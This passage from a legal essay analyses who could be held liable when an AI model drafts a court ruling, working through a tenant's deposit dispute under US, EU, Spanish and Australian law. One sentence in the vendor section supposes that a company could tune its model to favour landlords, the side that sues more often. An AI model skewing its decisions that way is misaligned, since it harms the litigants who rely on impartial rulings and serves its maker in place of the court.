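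A court could partly avoid this problem by relying on records instead of testimony. If a log showed that the judge signed the model's ruling a minute after it was produced, without opening the file, no one would need to ask what the judge was thinking. But judges could defeat such a test by leaving the file open for a few minutes. A judge with a target of 40 rulings a day would also be held liable for the effects of a workload that someone else had set. Immunity for the judge therefore seems right, though the case for it is weaker here than in *Bradley*. Public funds could still compensate the tenant without putting pressure on the judge.

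A legislature could also change the rule. In *Stump*, it mattered that no statute or earlier case had barred the judge's court from hearing such petitions. If a statute denied courts the power to issue decisions without human review, a litigant could argue much more plausibly that an AI ruling fell within the exception for a clear absence of jurisdiction.

### Officials who choose the system

*Forrester* makes immunity depend on what someone was doing, not on who they are. An Illinois judge, Howard White, demoted and then fired a probation officer, Cynthia Forrester. A jury found that he discriminated against her because she was a woman and awarded her $81,818.80. The Supreme Court held that White had no absolute immunity, because hiring and firing staff is administrative work, even when a judge does it and even if a court couldn't function without it.

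Buying software looks administrative too. A chief judge who chose the deposit model without testing it, or told staff to ignore its error rate, was arguably doing administrative work, as White was. Judges who instead adopted the system through a general court rule might have the separate immunity for legislation, since *Forrester* treats issuing a code of conduct for lawyers as rule-making.

The tenant would still face two serious obstacles. American officials without absolute immunity usually have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violate a clearly established right, and a misplaced burden of proof is normally an error of law, not a breach of the Constitution. He also can't get around the judge's immunity by suing her employer for her mistake. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeal court that covers Nevada, notes that an employer isn't liable for an employee's mistake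 when the employee is immune.

He might do better to ask a court to stop the use of the system. Nahmod Law (2025), a legal blog, points out that immunity from damages does not settle whether a court may issue an injunction against a judge. But Congress has restricted such injunctions since 1996, and an order about future cases would not return his deposit.

### Whether a vendor would be immune

The company that supplied the model is a more attractive defendant, since it has money and holds no judicial office. It could still claim immunity under the functional approach, because deciding who keeps a deposit is a judicial function whoever performs it. Immunity already covers jurors, and American courts generally extend it to law clerks who help judges decide cases. The developer of a model that drafts rulings could therefore argue that the model does a clerk's job. If losing parties could sue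 the company, they could use those suits to attack every final ruling. The company might also protect itself by tuning the model to favour whichever side sues more often, which in deposit cases would probably be the landlords.

The best authority against the vendor is *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993). A man convicted of bank robbery after a two-day trial had to wait four years for his appeal because the court reporter had lost many of her notes and failed to produce a transcript. He sued both her and the firm that supplied her to the court under a contract. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to give the reporter absolute immunity. Whoever claims such immunity has to justify it, based on the common law and the purpose of immunity. The common law had no tradition of protecting court reporters, whose profession barely existed before the late 19th century. Court reporters also have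 no discretion, because they must record every word. The Court added that a job can be difficult without being like a judge's.

The common law offers even less support for giving a software company immunity. Whether a model has discretion is harder to say. A program that transcribes testimony is in the same position as a court reporter, but one that decides what counts as "wear" makes the kind of choice that immunity exists to protect. However, the model makes that choice, and the tenant would be suing the company over its own decisions about how to design, test and sell the model. The company made those decisions for commercial reasons, long before it could have known about the dispute over his carpet.

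Vendors should therefore not have blanket immunity. A sensible court might allow claims about faults that don't depend on the merits, such as software dropping half of the tenant's exhibits, which closely resembles a court reporter losing their notes. It could leave disagreements about the meaning of "wear" to appeals.

*Stradford* gives vendors little support for claiming immunity. The High Court protected the guards who took Stradford to a cell, even though they worked for a private contractor, because they were carrying out a judge's order that looked valid. A vendor whose model writes the order, by contrast, contributes to the mistake.

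No court appears to have decided whether the maker of an AI judge is immune. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney’s AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports a related case, in which a lawyer sued after court officials referred her for discipline over a brief with AI-generated errors. A judge in New York held that the officials were immune, but declined to hear her state-law product liability claims against OpenAI and so did not rule on their merits.

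Even without immunity, a vendor is liable only if the tenant can show that it owed him a duty of care. American courts rarely recognize such a duty to strangers who lose only money.

### Arbitrators

Arbitrators are private individuals, but they have a similar immunity. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Antoine* quotes an 1880 treatise that lists them among the people judicial immunity protected. In England, the Arbitration Act 1996 makes arbitrators immune unless they act in bad faith. The arbitrator in Quebec who issued an award full of fictitious authorities would probably say that he was careless rather than dishonest. Under the English statute, a court that removes an arbitrator can order the arbitrator to repay fees, so the parties could recover some money without an award of damages.

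If the landlord and tenant agreed to an AI arbitrator, the company running it would probably limit its liability in the contract, so it might not need immunity. But a tenant who has to accept that clause to get the flat hasn't really negotiated it.

### When the state pays

In *Köbler v Austria* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a state is liable for a ruling by a court of last instance if the ruling manifestly infringes a rule of EU law that gives people rights, and the breach directly causes their loss. Gerhard Köbler, a professor at Innsbruck, had applied for a pay supplement for long service. Austria refused to count his years at universities in other EU countries, and its highest administrative court rejected his claim. Köbler lost his claim for compensation because the Austrian court's mistake was not manifest.

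The EU court saw no particular danger to judicial independence, because the state pays the damages and the judge doesn't. It also held that the original judgment remains final, because the claim for damages has a different purpose and can succeed without overturning it. These answers to the usual arguments for immunity apply equally well to AI rulings. To decide whether a breach is manifest, courts consider how clear the rule was and whether the mistake was excusable. An opinion that relied on an invented statute would be hard to excuse.

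Most deposit disputes depend on national law, which *Köbler* doesn't cover. But a business landlord's lease might require tenants to prove where any stain came from. The EU directive on unfair contract terms applies to residential leases from business landlords, and it lists clauses that shift the burden of proof onto a consumer as potentially unfair. In a country that allows no appeal over so small a sum, the first court is also the court of last instance. If its AI-generated ruling enforced the clause without applying the directive, the tenant would have an arguable claim against the state for his whole loss.

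Spain's scheme also covers mistakes about national law. Article 121 of its constitution entitles people to compensation from the state for judicial error and for the abnormal functioning of the justice system. Injured parties cannot sue the judge directly. To claim for judicial error, the tenant would first have to use every available appeal, then obtain a ruling that an error occurred, normally from the Supreme Court. He would have three months to start that action and would have to show that the mistake was glaring. If he failed, he would pay the costs, a risk few people would take for 1,200 euros.

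A claim for abnormal functioning is simpler because it needs no such ruling and goes straight to the Ministry of Justice. It covers problems such as lost files and long delays. If a court's software dropped the tenant's photograph before the model read the file, he could reasonably call that abnormal functioning. If the model read everything and misapplied the burden of proof, the ministry would probably call it a judicial error. Spanish lawmakers drew this distinction for human courts, where it is usually clear whether a judge reasoned badly or an office mislaid a document. With a model, the same software fault could cause either bad reasoning or a missing document.

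In the EU, the tenant might also claim under data protection law. If a court issued an automated ruling without the legal basis the GDPR requires, Article 82 would entitle him to compensation for any damage the breach caused. He would have to show that a lawful procedure would have produced a better result.

Most American states compensate people who were wrongly imprisoned, but those laws don't cover people who lose civil cases. Australia's act-of-grace payments could in principle cover any loss, but nobody is entitled to one.

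### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly covers software, including AI systems. To help people who can't examine the product, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

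This does not help the tenant, because a deposit that goes to the wrong person is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create liability by themselves.

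The limits produce some odd results. Suppose the court's software destroys the tenant's only copy of a dated photograph, and he loses for lack of proof. The directive covers material losses that result from a loss of data, so he could argue that it covers his deposit. If the software keeps the photograph but the model misreads the date, he gets nothing. Someone in Stradford's position might have a better claim than the tenant in either case. If a defective model led to a wrongful jail sentence, and the prisoner developed a recognized psychological illness, the manufacturer could be liable. The judge's part in the decision would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the prisoner.

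American product liability law has a similar gap. The details vary by state, but courts generally do not let people use it to recover purely financial losses from a manufacturer, and they disagree about whether software is a product.

### Contracts and insurance

The court can protect itself through its contract with the vendor, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at one year's fees. Suppose the court pays $2 a case for 10,000 cases a year, so the cap is $20,000. If the order of the papers determines 3% of the rulings, half of those are wrong, and each wrong ruling costs someone $1,200, then 150 people lose a total of $180,000 a year, and the cap would cover the full losses of 16 of them.

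The tenant also isn't a party to that contract, so he normally can't enforce it. A court with enough bargaining power could insist on a higher cap, a guaranteed error rate, access to logs and a clause that lets wronged litigants claim directly against the vendor. English law, for example, lets a contract give outsiders enforceable rights. The vendor would raise its price to cover the risk, which would give the court a better idea of what the system really costs.

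Insurance or a public fund could pay without anyone proving fault. In this example, a charge of 18 dollars a case would raise the 180,000 dollars, before administrative costs. If a later audit found that the order of the papers had led to a wrong ruling, the fund would pay the losing party and the winner would keep the judgment. This would suit a court with thousands of small, similar disputes, which could estimate its losses and test old files in bulk. It would suit custody or prison cases less well, because money is a poor remedy there and one mistake can do enormous harm.

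A compensation fund could make courts careless if someone else paid for it. Charging each court according to its error rate would reduce that risk, but courts might then become less willing to look for errors.

### Judicial discipline

Discipline can deter careless judges, but it does not compensate the tenant. Like Judge Wingate in Mississippi, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion with made-up citations and wrote about it to the head of the courts' administrative office, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). Federal judges have lifetime appointments, and The Washington Times (2025) reported tough questions about how they can be held accountable. The US complaints procedure for federal judges excludes complaints about whether a decision was right. A tenant could complain that the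 judge had delegated the case to a model, but not that the ruling misapplied the burden of proof.

LSJ's *How do we hold judges accountable for a thoroughly unacceptable abuse* argues that *Stradford* shows Australia needs a more independent and transparent way to handle complaints about federal judges. Such reforms matter more where judges have absolute immunity, because people have fewer other ways to hold them accountable for serious misconduct.

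### What the tenant could recover

The tenant's prospects depend heavily on where he lives and when he finds the mistake. The table assumes a loss of 1,680 dollars, or the same amount in local currency.

| Route | Main obstacle | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Deadline and cost | 1,200 from the landlord, perhaps some costs |
| Claim against the judge | Judicial immunity | Nothing |
| Claim against US court officials | Qualified immunity, no constitutional breach | Almost certainly nothing |
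| Negligence claim against the vendor | No duty to prevent purely financial loss | Probably nothing |
| EU product liability | Purely financial loss | Nothing, unless the product destroyed his data |
| *Köbler* claim | Manifest breach of EU law by a court of last instance | Up to 1,680, in rare cases |
| Spanish claim for judicial error | Failed appeals and a ruling that the error was glaring | Up to 1,680, with a risk of paying costs |
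| Spanish claim for abnormal functioning | Proof of a malfunction | Up to 1,680 |
| GDPR compensation | Proof that an unlawful procedure caused the loss | Up to 1,680, perhaps something for distress |
| Act-of-grace payment in Australia | The government's discretion | Whatever the government offers |
| Contract between court and vendor | The tenant is not a party | Nothing, unless the contract gives him rights |
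| Insurance or a public fund | The court must have set one up | Probably 1,200 |
| Judicial discipline | No power to award compensation | Nothing |

An American tenant who misses the deadline for an appeal will therefore probably bear the whole loss, as he would if a human judge had made the same mistake. But a model's mistake may affect many more people. If the model misplaced the burden of proof in his case, it probably did so in hundreds of others, and many of the tenants in those cases will also have missed the deadline. A legislature could reopen all these cases at once, for example by giving the tenants a new period to appeal, starting when the court announces the fault. That would cost the state little, because the landlords who should have lost would return most of the money.
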